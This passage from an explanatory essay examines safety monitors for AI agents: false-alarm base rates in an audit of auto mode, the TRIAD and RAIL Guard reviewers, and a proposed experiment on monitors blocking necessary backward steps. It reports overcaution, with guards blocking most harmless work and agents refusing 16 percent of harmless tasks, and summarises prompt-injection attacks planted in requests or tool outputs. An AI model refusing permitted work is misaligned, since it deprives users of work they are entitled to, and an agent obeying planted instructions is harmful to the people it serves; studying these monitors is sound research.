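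This doesn't mean that the monitors stopped half of all safe work. The audit divides false alarms by *all alarms*, while Anthropic divides them by *all benign actions*. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common danger is. If p is the share of actions that are dangerous, f the false-positive rate and c the share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches, it equals

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

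The next table applies auto mode's rates, f = 0.4 percent and c = 83 percent, to 10,000 actions with different amounts of danger.

| Dangerous actions | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 3 | 92% |
| 40 | 40 | 33 | 55% |
| 400 | 38 | 332 | 10% |

The monitor's error rates are the same in every row. It blocks one safe action in 250, but the share of its alarms that are false ranges from 10 to 92 percent. So an audit like the one by Yan and colleagues could find that half of auto mode's alarms were false without contradicting Anthropic's figure.

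The share also changed when Yan and colleagues applied two of the monitors to another collection of runs, falling from 57.9 to 26.1 percent for one and from 45.4 to 8.8 percent for the other. A collection with more unsafe runs could cause this drop even if the monitors flagged safe runs just as often. Each alarm in the audit also concerns a whole run, which may contain many actions, rather than a single action. The audit doesn't report how many safe runs raised no alarm, so nobody can convert its percentages into a false-positive rate.

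For people who have to investigate alarms, though, the audit's figure is the relevant one, because if half of the alarms are false, they may start to dismiss the genuine ones. Raising the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the monitors gave similar scores to false and genuine alarms. Yan and colleagues instead trained a model to rank alarms so that people could first check those most likely to be false. About 23 of the first 27 alarms it listed were false, compared with 12 when they ranked alarms by the monitors' own scores.

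Their method doesn't change the original decisions, so it can't save a task that a monitor has already stopped. It might still help a designer notice that a monitor keeps blocking the same kind of step.

### Letting the agent revise its plan

Some reviewers give the agent a chance to change its plan instead of only allowing or blocking an action. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, describe one called TRIAD. Before each action, a guard model reads the task, the history and the agent's stated plan, and returns one of three decisions:

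- **Proceed:** the action runs.
- **Update:** the agent receives specific feedback and proposes another action, which the guard checks again. It can do this up to three times.
- **Refuse:** the agent declines the task.

The researchers combined 51 harmless tasks with 40 malicious instructions planted in either the user's request or a tool's output. A good guard should stop the attack and let the agent finish the original task. The table averages the results over both kinds of attack and three agents: Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. ToolSafe, an earlier system, makes an allow-or-block decision and gives only a general hint to try something safer.

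| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 20.1% |
| ToolSafe | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| TRIAD, guard without special training | 5.2% | 21.0% |
| TRIAD, trained guard | 9.1% | 67.3% |

ToolSafe stopped most attacks but also blocked most of the work. With the trained guard, agents completed about eight times as many tasks, although slightly more attacks succeeded. Offering a third decision wasn't enough by itself, since the untrained guard had the same three options but tended to refuse the whole task when only part of it was unsafe. With the trained guard's feedback, one more revision resolved 93 percent of update decisions.

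With the trained guard, four agents still refused an average of 16 percent of tasks in a separate harmless set, compared with under 2 percent without any guard. In a test with Qwen3-32B, TRIAD also raised the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

Sun and colleagues tested prompt injection and harmful requests, but not backward steps. Their agents could drop the planted instruction and return to the original task. In the rebuilding problem, every revised plan would still have to lift block A, so the agent could succeed only if the guard changed its verdict. TRIAD's guard could in principle do so, because it reads the agent's stated plan, which may explain what the step is for. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive that explanation.

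A more favorable result for simple blocking comes from Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, who work for the company that makes the guard they tested. They ran four language models on 400 scenarios involving tool use, such as financial transactions and file operations. Reviewing each tool call before it ran reduced unsafe actions from 10.6 to 7.7 percent, with a false-positive rate of 2.2 percent. Task completion hardly changed, at 70.2 percent without the guard and 70.8 percent with it. (A figure in the same paper puts completion at 34 to 38 percent, but also shows it as stable.)

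When the agents could also revise their plans, the unsafe rate was 7.1 percent and the false-positive rate 1.7 percent. None of the 31 attempted revisions led to a different unsafe action. So review doesn't always reduce how much work gets done. But Verma and colleagues tested whether agents would make unsafe tool calls, not whether they could complete long plans or get past a necessary step the reviewer kept blocking.

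### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how often a monitor that judges progress blocks necessary steps in tasks where every solution must go backward. The figures for auto mode and Auto-review come from reviewers that judge whether actions are harmful, and their developers don't report separate rates for actions that undo earlier work. The studies of rejection and revision deal with policy violations, attacks and other unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans, rather than single actions, among the most important open problems in their field, but that doesn't address whether a progress monitor blocks a safe plan.

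The experiment would be fairly easy to run on blocks. The Sussman anomaly and the rebuilding problem make a matched pair, because only the rebuilding problem forces a backward step. Researchers could generate many such pairs and use VAL to confirm which plans work. They would run the agent first without a monitor and then with one that judges progress, and count both completed tasks and blocked actions. The tests should also include accidental losses, because otherwise a monitor that approved everything would get a perfect score.

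We already know the result for a zero-tolerance monitor that counts subgoals, but not what a language model would do if instructed to approve only actions that make progress. It might approve moving block A as a necessary step, or reject the move because it would undo a finished subgoal.

Researchers would also need to find out what share of real tasks require a backward step under the measures people use. If 2 percent do and the monitor permanently blocks half of those, 1 percent of all tasks can't be completed. If 20 percent do and the monitor blocks all of those, a fifth of all tasks can't be completed.
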